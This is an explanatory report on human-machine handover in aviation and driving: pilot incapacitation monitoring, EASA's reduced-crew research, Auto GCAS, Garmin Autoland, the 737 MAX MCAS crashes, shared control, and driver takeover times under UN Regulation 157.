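Even if the system never misses a real event, only about one alarm in 100 is genuine. When an event is rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate is small, which is known as the base-rate problem.

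Roelen and colleagues give several rates that can replace the assumed one. The last column still uses an assumed false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 hours.

| Event | Events per million flight hours | False alarms per event |
|---|---|---|
| In-flight medical incapacitation, from US airline records | Up to 0.45 | At least 220 |
| Sudden, complete incapacitation at age 55–64, upper estimate | 1.04 | 96 |
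| The same at age 25–44, upper estimate | 0.06 | About 1,700 |
| Pilot took over from a totally incapacitated colleague, survey | 100 | 1 |
| Pilot took over from a subtly incapacitated colleague, survey | 600 | 0.2 |

The first figure is uncertain, because the report's conclusion gives 0.45 per *ten* million hours. That rate would mean at least 2,200 false alarms per event.

The survey figures are far higher. About 6,300 European pilots reported how often incapacitation had occurred during their careers. Many counted fatigue and stomach upsets, and a few gave answers as high as 999, which raised the averages. The true rates of serious incapacitation are probably much lower. Still, the survey suggests that subtle incapacitation is several times as common as total incapacitation.

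Sensors are best at detecting a total collapse, which is so rare that nearly every alarm will be false. Subtle incapacitation is common enough for alarms to be believable, but sensors are worst at detecting it.

A hundred false alarms for each real one can be tolerable. A pilot who spent 300 hours a year alone at the controls (an invented figure) would get a false alarm about once in 33 years. This would hardly matter if the alarm were only a chime that the pilot could cancel, but it would matter much more if the system woke the other pilot or locked the controls, because the pilot flying would nearly always be healthy.

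A sensible design would therefore first prompt the pilot for a response. This removes many false alarms, and even a one-minute prompt could be quick enough. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds. But a confused or exhausted pilot may still answer the prompt correctly. A second pilot can notice that a decision makes no sense, ask about it, and judge the reply.

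The case for having only one pilot at the controls depends largely on monitoring. A commonly used ICAO rule assumes that a second pilot reduces the risk from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. To match that, the monitoring, the autopilot and the pilot who has to be woken could together fail in no more than one of every 1,000 incapacitations. If one incapacitation occurs per million flight hours, airlines would need a billion flight hours to observe 1,000 of them.

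Roelen and colleagues propose that the probability of failing to detect incapacitation should be of the order of one in 100,000 per flight hour or less. This limit seems much too weak for total collapse. If it is the probability that a pilot collapses and the system misses it, an aircraft with no monitoring would meet the limit, because pilots collapse only about once in a million hours. The limit makes more sense for how often the equipment may break down. For subtle incapacitation at the survey's rate, the limit would be demanding, because the system could miss only one case in 60.

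### EASA's study of smaller crews

EU rules require two pilots on airliners. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other sleeps. An EASA research project led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre examined whether this could be as safe as ordinary two-pilot flying. It also made a preliminary study of the risks of single-pilot operations, with one pilot for the whole flight.

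Pilots already fly alone for short periods, such as when a colleague takes a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes. The proposed periods would last 120 to 150 minutes. Even the short periods carry some risk. *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says* (Dubois) describes a flight that continued on autopilot for about ten minutes after the only pilot in the cockpit became incapacitated.

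*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the project's larger experiment, which took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. Nine crews had to deal with an increasingly ill passenger and the failure of two hydraulic systems while one pilot was out of the cockpit. The returning pilot was supposed to observe for 15 minutes before helping, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking.

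- In the hydraulic failure, three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload between 8 and 10, near their limit.
- One accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because another warning sounded.
- In the medical emergency, one chose an airport that was closed. He found the mistake while explaining his decision to the returning pilot.
- Six of the nine returning pilots broke the 15-minute rule during the hydraulic failure, and five did so during the medical emergency.

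These errors show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. No ordinary two-pilot crew flew the same problems for comparison. The absent pilots had been waiting in a briefing room or coffee bar, not sleeping. Several pilots called the 15-minute rule artificial, but people who had been asleep might not follow it any better in an emergency.

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) let pilots sleep. Five crews arrived at an A320 simulator at three in the morning. In three crews, the resting pilot was woken early and had to deal with an engine fire within minutes. These crews completed the tested actions as quickly as the two crews whose resting pilot woke on schedule. But one of the three pilots woken early felt unfit to act, so his colleague did everything alone. With only five crews, the similar times are weak evidence that sleep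 inertia is harmless.

Four of the five crews also reported high fatigue among the pilots left on duty during the solo period, and several of these pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A design that relies on one person staying alert may therefore make that person less alert.

Cabin crew could check on the lone pilot, for example every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, help would then take seven and a half minutes to arrive on average, five times as long as the 90 seconds in the 1971 simulation. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew. Toilet breaks are another difficulty, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, and the solo period can last two and a half hours.

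Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The main gaps were in detecting incapacitation, coping with sleep inertia and replacing the second pilot's checks. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use, so the finding does not prove that the concept is unsafe, but the manufacturers still have to provide the evidence that it is safe.

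### The argument in late 2026

Manufacturers argue that cruise is already highly automated and that new systems could do most of the second pilot's work. Some aircraft can already descend automatically after losing cabin pressure, or automatically avoid another aircraft. Pilots in the A350 experiment agreed that the aircraft's automation made the failures manageable, though several said they would have been much harder to handle in an older aircraft. The arrangement would also give pilots more opportunity to sleep.

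The commercial benefit is unclear. The concept is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, but Zon and Roelen found no sign that regulators would relax the limits on working hours, so they expected no economic gain. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, says the purpose is to stretch those limits.

Pilots' unions object that a lone pilot has nobody to check their work, share a sudden workload or take over. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined their campaign in December 2026, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions have jobs to protect, but EASA's researchers identified the same three problems. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) also argues that these operations need a new way of assessing medical risk, because current methods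 assume a second pilot. Simons worked on the EASA project, so the paper is not fully independent of EASA's research.

afm.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) describes EASA's position as a temporary pause and expects Airbus to continue its research. EASA now plans to develop a "smart cockpit", with monitoring of alertness and incapacitation, for aircraft that still have two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves its benefit there. In September 2026 the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

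According to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026), the US FAA withdrew long-standing exemptions in September that let one pilot fly some Cessna Citation business jets, and was weighing alternatives in October. The dispute does not concern airliners, which are much larger.

Testing the monitors with two pilots on board is a good way to measure false alarms, because the second pilot can see whether the first is well. If the monitors ran for 30,000 flight hours without a false alarm, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours. Measuring how many real collapses the monitors miss would take far longer. At one collapse per million hours, 100 million hours of flying would include only about 100 collapses.

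## When should a machine take control from a person?

A machine should take control when the person cannot act in time, the machine has good information about the danger, and a mistaken intervention would do little harm. The automatic systems that pull fighter jets out of dives largely meet these conditions and have saved about a dozen pilots. Boeing's original flight software for the 737 MAX did not meet them, and 346 people died in two crashes.

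### Four degrees of intervention

A takeover function takes control from a person, for example when a crash is imminent or the pilot has collapsed. Designers also have milder options.

| Intervention | Example | Trigger | Can the person cancel it? | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An alarm telling airline pilots to pull up | The aircraft is heading for terrain | They can ignore it | It distracts people, who may stop believing it |
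| Limit on commands | Airbus airliners' limits on banking and pulling up | The pilot asks for more than the limit | Not in normal operation | The pilot cannot make a manoeuvre they need |
| Brief override | A fighter jet's automatic pull-up | A crash is imminent | Yes | The aircraft makes a sudden, needless manoeuvre |
| Full control | Garmin's emergency landing system | Someone presses a button, or the system detects an emergency | Yes | The aircraft flies a healthy pilot to an airport they did not choose |

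A limit on commands affects only people who ask for something extreme. In normal operation, an Airbus A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the stick. This prevents many mistakes, but it also stops a pilot who has a good reason to bank further.

### How a fighter jet avoids the ground

A hard turn in a fighter can drain blood from the pilot's brain and make the pilot lose consciousness. A conscious pilot may also focus so hard on a target that they forget the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

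The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force and NASA. It works in five steps:

1. The system finds the aircraft's position and looks up the surrounding terrain in a digital map on board.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape manoeuvre now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain.
4. When any further delay would mean hitting the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight.
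5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot, who can also override it at any point.

A simplified calculation shows how late the system can wait. Over flat ground, the height an aircraft needs to recover is about

*h* = *Vt* sin *γ* + *V*²(1 − cos *γ*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)*g*)

where *V* is its speed, *γ* the angle of the dive, *t* the time it takes to roll upright, *n* the strength of the pull (here 5) and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the height lost during the roll, and the second is the height lost while the path curves upwards. For an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second that takes one second to roll,

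- 30-degree dive: 125 + 213 ≈ 340 metres
- 60-degree dive: 217 + 796 ≈ 1,010 metres

A fixed minimum height would therefore be a poor trigger, because a height that left enough room to recover from a steep dive would make the system constantly interrupt pilots in shallow ones.

### Keeping needless activations low

Fighter pilots dive toward the ground on purpose, so a cautious system would interfere with their flying. If the designers added a two-second margin to the 60-degree dive, the system would act at about 1,450 metres. It would take control during an attack from a pilot who planned to pull out at 1,200 metres, and that pilot might switch the system off before the next flight.

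The designers therefore ranked their aims. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Under Air Combat Command's published requirements, it should activate "only … when required to prevent ground collisions". Waiting until the last moment helps avoid unnecessary activations, because a pilot who is going to pull up will nearly always have done so by then. But it also leaves the system no spare time if the map or the predicted path is wrong.

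In its first save, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack just over 500 feet (about 150 metres) above the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### How many pilots has it saved?

The highest official count, on an undated Lockheed Martin page, is 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved by automatic ground collision avoidance since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's count probably includes one more recent save.

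The evidence is most convincing when the pilot was unconscious. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who passed out in an F-16 and later met the engineers who had tested the system. Popular Science reports two more cases from 2020, in which the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. They might have woken without it, but in the 60-degree dive described above, a pilot at 2,600 feet is less than four seconds from the ground.

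Calling an event a save still requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. The count of saves also leaves out needless pull-ups, so it does not show how well the designers met their second aim. The research laboratory, as the system's developer, estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but this figure is not a measured success rate.

Armed forces seem convinced of the system's value. The US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had signed a contract for a similar system on its F-16s.

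### Landing without a pilot

A brief pull-up does not help if the pilot never wakes up. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, designed Autoland for small aircraft whose only pilot may be incapacitated. The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes how it works:

1. **Activation.** A pilot or passenger presses a button. The system can also start by itself, for instance after an automatic emergency descent caused by low cabin pressure.
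2. **Choice of airport.** The autopilot holds the aircraft level, or climbs to avoid terrain, while the software compares airports by factors such as runway size, wind and rain.
3. **Radio calls.** The system broadcasts the aircraft's position and announces that the pilot is incapacitated. Passengers can talk to air traffic control through a touchscreen.
4. **Landing.** The system flies the approach, touches down, steers along the runway, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

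Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. It also had to meet a lower reliability standard than the systems that land airliners in fog, which need two or three copies of important equipment. Garmin argued that Autoland would activate only after something had gone badly wrong, and regulators generally agreed.

Suppose a pilot collapses once in a million flight hours and Autoland fails in one landing out of 1,000 (both figures are assumptions). The resulting rate of failed landings is

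- 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = one per billion flight hours

That matches the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners, although the landing system itself is far less reliable. The argument depends on the first fraction, so it does not hold if healthy pilots use the system.

### The first emergency use

The first emergency use, on 20 December 2025, did involve healthy pilots. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, according to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, quoted in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025). The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed there safely.

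The pilots could have cancelled it but decided not to. The operator explained in King Air Magazine (2026) that the pilots were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could only keep the whole emergency system on or switch it all off. They were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

In the same magazine, two flying instructors, Joe and Deanna Casey, disagree about that decision. Joe thinks good pilots respond to an emergency by flying the aircraft, and that this flight did not need saving. Deanna says the pilots made a correct decision, though not the only correct one, and that she would probably have switched Autoland off. Both views are reasonable, because nobody can tell how well the crew would have managed flying by hand. The flight shows that Autoland can land an aircraft in difficult conditions, but not that it has saved a life.

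The King Air's Autoland landing also revealed problems with the design. While the system was announcing over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, one of the pilots said they could communicate only on the emergency frequency. Somebody else on the radio said the pilots would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. Emergency crews met the aircraft and found nobody to treat. The flight manual did not mention that the system cannot go around, which a pilot supervising the landing would want to know. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that Garmin told The Air Current it was learning from the event, and that the FAA opened an investigation.

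*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, that activation was still the only recorded emergency use of the system. This is not surprising given the hours flown. Joe Casey estimated that equipped aircraft had flown about 250,000 hours by the end of 2025. At his assumed 150 hours per aircraft a year, they would have flown about another 250,000 hours by October 2026. At a rate of one pilot collapse per million hours, the expected number of collapses in those 500,000 hours is 0.5. Private pilots may collapse more often than that, but years could still easily pass between the emergencies the system was built for.

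AIN's *NTSB* (2026) describes a 2024 flight in which the pilot of another King Air died of cardiac arrest and a passenger landed the plane safely. Most passengers could not do that. The Epic E1000 AX, a small aircraft whose Autoland the FAA recently certified, has buttons throughout the cabin that activate the system (Ryan, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*, 2026).

### MCAS

Boeing's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) intervened against pilots who were awake and flying correctly. The 737 MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up further when it is already high. Boeing added MCAS so that the controls would feel the way certification rules require.

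The original version of MCAS acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switch, it pushed the nose down again.

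MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to the 2019 report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the left sensor, which a repair shop had set wrongly, read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

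Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals or training. It had assumed that pilots would treat a fault as an ordinary runaway stabiliser and respond within seconds. But the false reading also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, so the crew had several apparent problems at once. Another crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim motor that moves the stabiliser and reached their destination. The design depended on the crew finding the right switches in time.

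Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau reported in 2022 that the left sensor had failed shortly after take-off, and named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause. Before the crash, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the danger and the switches that turn off the stabiliser's motor. The crew used the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser's hand wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

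The NTSB, which took part in the investigation, agreed about MCAS but objected that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at high thrust. The objection is fair but does little to excuse the design, because a safety function should not need a nearly perfect response from frightened people whenever one sensor fails.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019. The FAA let it return in November 2020 after requiring several changes:

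- MCAS compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.
- Manuals describe the system, and pilots have to train for it in a simulator.

A disagreement between two sensors shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Switching MCAS off is then a good response, because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it.

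### Sharing control instead

A machine can take partial control, which engineers call shared control. For example, a driver and a lane-keeping system may both apply force to the steering wheel, and the driver can override the system by applying more force.

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested two other arrangements, both based on "capacity for manoeuvre". This is how much further the controls can move before they reach their limit:

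*c* = 1 − |*u*| ÷ *u*ₘₐₓ

where *u* is the control input and *u*ₘₐₓ its limit. If the limit is 3 units and the autopilot is using 2.25, a quarter of the capacity remains. An autopilot may use up this reserve without the pilot noticing, then disconnect when it can do no more and hand over an aircraft that is hard to control.

In an experiment by Eraslan and colleagues, the autopilot flew until a fault changed how the aircraft responded. A sound then signalled the participant to take over with a joystick and keep a dot inside a moving circle. The experiment compared three timings with 15 people, one of them a pilot. The "jolt" in the table is how much the average error rose in the ten seconds after the fault.

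| When the sound came | Tracking error | Jolt |
|---|---|---|
| No handover, autopilot only | 478 | – |
| 5.5 seconds after the fault | 383 | 216 |
| At the moment of the fault | 354 | 82 |
| 1.1 seconds after, when the reserve changed abnormally | 348 | 26 |

People did better than this simple autopilot, and the late handover caused the biggest jolt. The difference in tracking error between the last two rows is too small to mean much. With a milder fault and only three participants, the jolt was about the same at all three timings. The experiment did not test whether pilots would notice the shrinking reserve, because the sound signaled when to act.

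In the other arrangement, the autopilot kept flying a simulated F-16 throughout, and the person adjusted how hard it could work the controls. When the autopilot asked for an input *u* above a set threshold *b*, the system reduced it to

(*u* + *μb*) ÷ (1 + *μ*)

and the person chose *μ* with a lever. With a threshold of 2.25 and a limit of 3, suppose the autopilot asks for 2.9. If *μ* is 1, it gets about 2.58 and keeps 14 per cent in reserve. If *μ* is 10, it gets about 2.31 and keeps 23 per cent. A higher setting saves more capacity for the next problem, but the aircraft follows its intended path less closely.

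Ten people from the first experiment used this system while two faults in a row reduced the controls to 20 and then 15 per cent of their normal effectiveness. Person and autopilot together followed the commands more accurately and kept more control capacity in reserve than any of three autopilots working alone. But the researchers had taught the participants good settings for each kind of fault, and sounds and colours showed when a fault occurred and how severe it was. For the best results, the software also supplied an estimate of the damage, which would be the pilot's job in the proposed design.

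Eraslan and colleagues call the work a first step and want larger studies with experienced pilots and realistic simulators. For now, it suggests that a person can help an autopilot that is performing poorly without taking over from it, but this shared control would not help if the pilot were unconscious.

### Who should have the final say?

The case for leaving a person in control is that people can notice things no sensor measures, and that somebody has to answer for the flight, which under aviation rules is the pilot in command. The Air Current concludes that if the landing in Colorado had gone badly, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed, whether or not they had enough information to supervise the system. In a report for NASA, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) point out that current safety methods rely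 on automation handing authority back to a person when there is a problem.

The argument for letting the machine take control is that the person may be unconscious, panicking or mistaken. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant quoted by The Air Current, adds that fully automating a function is generally safer than automating part of it, because it leaves fewer chances for misunderstandings between person and machine. Modern engine controls are already fully automated.

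A machine may take control because of false data, and extra sensors do not fully protect against this. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of three units supplying angle-of-attack readings had sent false ones, and that a flaw in the software that compared the readings failed to filter some of them out.

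A rough calculation shows when an override is worth the risk. Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real when the system acts, and *r* the probability that the person would have dealt with it anyway. Let *L* be the harm from a crash and *h* the average harm from a needless intervention. If the intervention works whenever the danger is real, it does more good than harm when

*q*(1 − *r*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*h*

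Two invented cases show how much the answer can vary:

- A needless pull-up does a thousandth of the harm of a crash, and the pilot would never have recovered (*r* = 0). The system only needs to be right more than about 0.1 per cent of the time.
- A needless intervention is as bad as a crash, and pilots would have handled 99 per cent of the real dangers themselves. The system needs to be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

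Auto GCAS resembles the first case. It waits until few pilots are still about to pull up and a crash is nearly certain, so *r* is small and *q* is large. Its manoeuvre is short and usually leaves the aircraft in a safer position, so *h* is small too.

The original MCAS was closer to the second. Airline pilots rarely fly at a dangerously high angle of attack and can usually recover if they do, so *r* was high. Because real emergencies of this kind were so rare, faulty sensors would cause a large share of activations, which made *q* low. MCAS could activate repeatedly and crews were not trained for it, so *h* was very large. Boeing later improved *q* by comparing the sensors and reduced *h* by limiting what MCAS could do.

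Letting the person cancel the intervention also reduces *h*, provided that they know how and the machine does not start again a few seconds later. In a fighter, this adds little risk, because an unconscious pilot will not cancel a rescue. It is harder to do safely in an aircraft full of passengers. Garmin wanted pilots to be able to disconnect Autoland but worried that frantic passengers would do so, and put the touchscreen where it would keep their hands away from the controls. Sometimes a machine should not give anyone control immediately, as with the swerving car in AV-PsySafe that did not hand over control when its driver requested it.

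*q* is the hardest of these quantities to estimate in advance. Designers could measure it by installing a new takeover function with its connection to the controls switched off and recording each time it would have acted. If the function would have overridden hundreds of pilots who then landed normally, it isn't ready to be connected.

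## Can a person take control back in time?

A person can usually take control back in time if they are awake, have several seconds' notice and face a simple situation. In experiments, drivers take about three seconds on average to first brake or steer after the car asks them to take over. Some take far longer, and even a fast response can be poor, because people often act before they understand what is happening. A safe design therefore has to allow for someone who responds late, does the wrong thing or does not respond at all.

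### From request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself while the person behind the wheel reads. When the car issues a takeover request, that person has to

1. notice the request
2. look up at the road
3. put down whatever they are holding, and get their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals
4. understand the scene, including any vehicles behind and alongside
5. act, usually by braking or steering
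6. bring the car back under stable control

The stages of taking back control overlap, and drivers often act before they fully understand the scene. In simulator studies that gave drivers five or seven seconds' notice, they typically looked at the road within a second and had their hands on the wheel within two. By then they may not know whether the next lane is free. Some brake mainly to give themselves time to think.

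Researchers usually report the takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. An input commonly counts as deliberate once the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. The time budget runs from the request until the car would reach the obstacle or the limit of what it can handle. After the first input, the driver has the rest of that budget for the manoeuvre. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) calls takeover time "informative but incomplete" because it leaves out how well the driver handles the car afterwards.

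### Five seconds or seven?

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. The participants did a visual task on a screen and had been told the system was flawless. The vehicle ahead then swerved away, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and the car sounded a takeover request either five or seven seconds before it would hit the wreckage. A second group met the same crash while driving by hand, without a warning sound.

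| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | By hand, 5 s | By hand, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| Highest acceleration, average | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

People given seven seconds acted about a second later than those given five, so they spent roughly half of the extra time deciding. The seven-second group still swerved or braked about twice as hard as people who had been driving by hand and had only five seconds. In both automated groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that a vehicle in the blind spot could have caused a collision.

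The groups were small, with mostly young participants, and the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. The experiment supports the claim that automation leaves people worse prepared more strongly than the claim that seven seconds is much safer than five. Researchers have still used seven seconds as a standard time budget ever since.

### When nobody is in a hurry

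Many handovers are routine, such as those at a motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, and those reading a newspaper were slower and their times varied more.

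The long times show how much time people take when a car lets them choose. These people had no reason to rush, so they might still have reacted fast enough to avoid a crash in an emergency. A system that treated a driver as unresponsive after five seconds would have been wrong about some of them.

### What 129 studies add

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

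The meta-analysis also compared conditions within the same study:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or tablet | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower* |
| Traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower* |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster* |
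| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster* |

(An asterisk marks a result from five or fewer studies.)

When people have more time to take over, they respond more slowly because they use the extra time to check mirrors or adjust their seat. A short takeover time is therefore a poor target for designers, since people tend to respond fastest in the most dangerous situations. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

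The practice effect is one reason to distrust the average. In most of the experiments, each person took over several times, so many of the recorded responses came from people who had just practiced. A car owner might get a takeover request after months without one. The averages also left out drivers who never responded, and only five of the studies used a real car.

### Why the average misleads

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second.

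| Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|
| 2.72 s, the average in the meta-analysis | 98 m |
| 7 s, a common budget in experiments | 253 m |
| 10 s | 361 m |
| 25.7 s, the slowest unhurried driver | 928 m |

On a dry road, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared can stop from this speed in about 82 metres. An average driver would travel farther than that before touching the brake.

Crashes depend mostly on the slowest drivers, and an average contains little information about them. Takeover times are skewed, with many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the time follows the usual bell shape, is a reasonable model. The share of drivers who need longer than a budget *b* is then

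1 − Φ((ln *b* − ln *m*) ÷ *σ*)

where *m* is the median time, *σ* measures the spread, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table compares two invented groups of drivers who both average 2.72 seconds.

| Budget | Too slow if the spread is small (*σ* = 0.4) | Too slow if the spread is large (*σ* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1 in 24 | 1 in 9 |
| 7 s | 1 in 190 | 1 in 22 |
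| 10 s | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 74 |

With ten seconds' notice, the more varied group misses the deadline about 50 times as often, even though both groups have the same average. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a high average also tended to have a large spread, so the average is somewhat useful. But they warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data cannot show which time budget is safe. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) similarly advises designers to consider the range of times, not just the average.

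### Takeovers on real roads

The largest recent set of road data comes from Level 2 cars, whose drivers are already supposed to be watching the road. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and examined 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. They left out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

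In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Roughly three-quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds.

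This finding shows that the danger often peaks after the handover, when many measurements of takeover time have already stopped. It does not mean that three-quarters of the drivers took over badly, because the time to collision can keep falling even when a driver brakes hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is four seconds. If the other car keeps a steady speed, braking at 2 metres per second squared would avoid a crash with 15 metres to spare. The time to collision would still fall at first, because it starts to rise only when the braking exceeds 10² ÷ 40 = 2.5 metres per second squared.

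These drivers mostly took control by choice, so the data don't show how quickly someone absorbed in a film would respond to a request to take over. Some cars also give far less notice than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars that alerted the driver only about half a second before leaving their lane, which is hardly enough time for even an alert driver to respond.

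### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the approval requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 features for motorway-type roads. Countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the original regulation took effect in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes.

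A handover under the regulation works like this:

1. The car finds a reason to hand back control. If it knows about the reason in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it has to ask early enough that it could still stop before getting there. If the reason is unexpected, it has to ask as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The car issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. It also has to switch off whatever the driver was watching on the built-in screens, as UNECE explains. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds.
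3. The car keeps driving while it waits. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system gives up the steering only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze.
4. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds after the request. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

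The check on attention deals sensibly with people who grab the wheel before they have looked at the road. At 130 km/h, the full sequence takes

- waiting: 36.1 × 10 ≈ 361 metres
- braking: 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

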